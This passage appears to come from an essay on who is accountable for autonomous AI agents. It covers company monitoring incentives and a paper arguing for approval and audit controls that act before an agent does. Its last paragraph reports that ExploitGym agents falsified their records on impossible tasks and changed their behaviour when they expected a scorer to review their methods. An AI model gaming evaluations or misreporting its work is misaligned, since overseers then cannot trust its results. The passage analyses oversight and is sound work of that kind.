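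For a week, OpenAI didn't know about its role, so no fine for silence, however large, could have made it report. Penalties might persuade a company to monitor its agents better, but only if they punish poor monitoring itself. If the law punishes a company only for problems it knew about, the company can reduce its risk of punishment by not finding out about them.

*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026), by a researcher at Los Alamos National Laboratory, adds that fines and lawsuits penalize the company but not the AI agent that chose the action, because the agent has no career or reputation to protect. The paper accepts that holding the company responsible is often the right answer, but argues that the company has to meet that responsibility through controls that operate before the agent acts, such as a separate process to approve and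 audit what the agent proposes.

The ExploitGym agents did respond to one threat of review. They had usable answers within hours but held back from relying on them because they expected the scorer to check how they had got them, though OpenAI had never built such a check. Many of their tasks were impossible, so honest work could not earn a pass, and the agents put their effort into falsifying the record.
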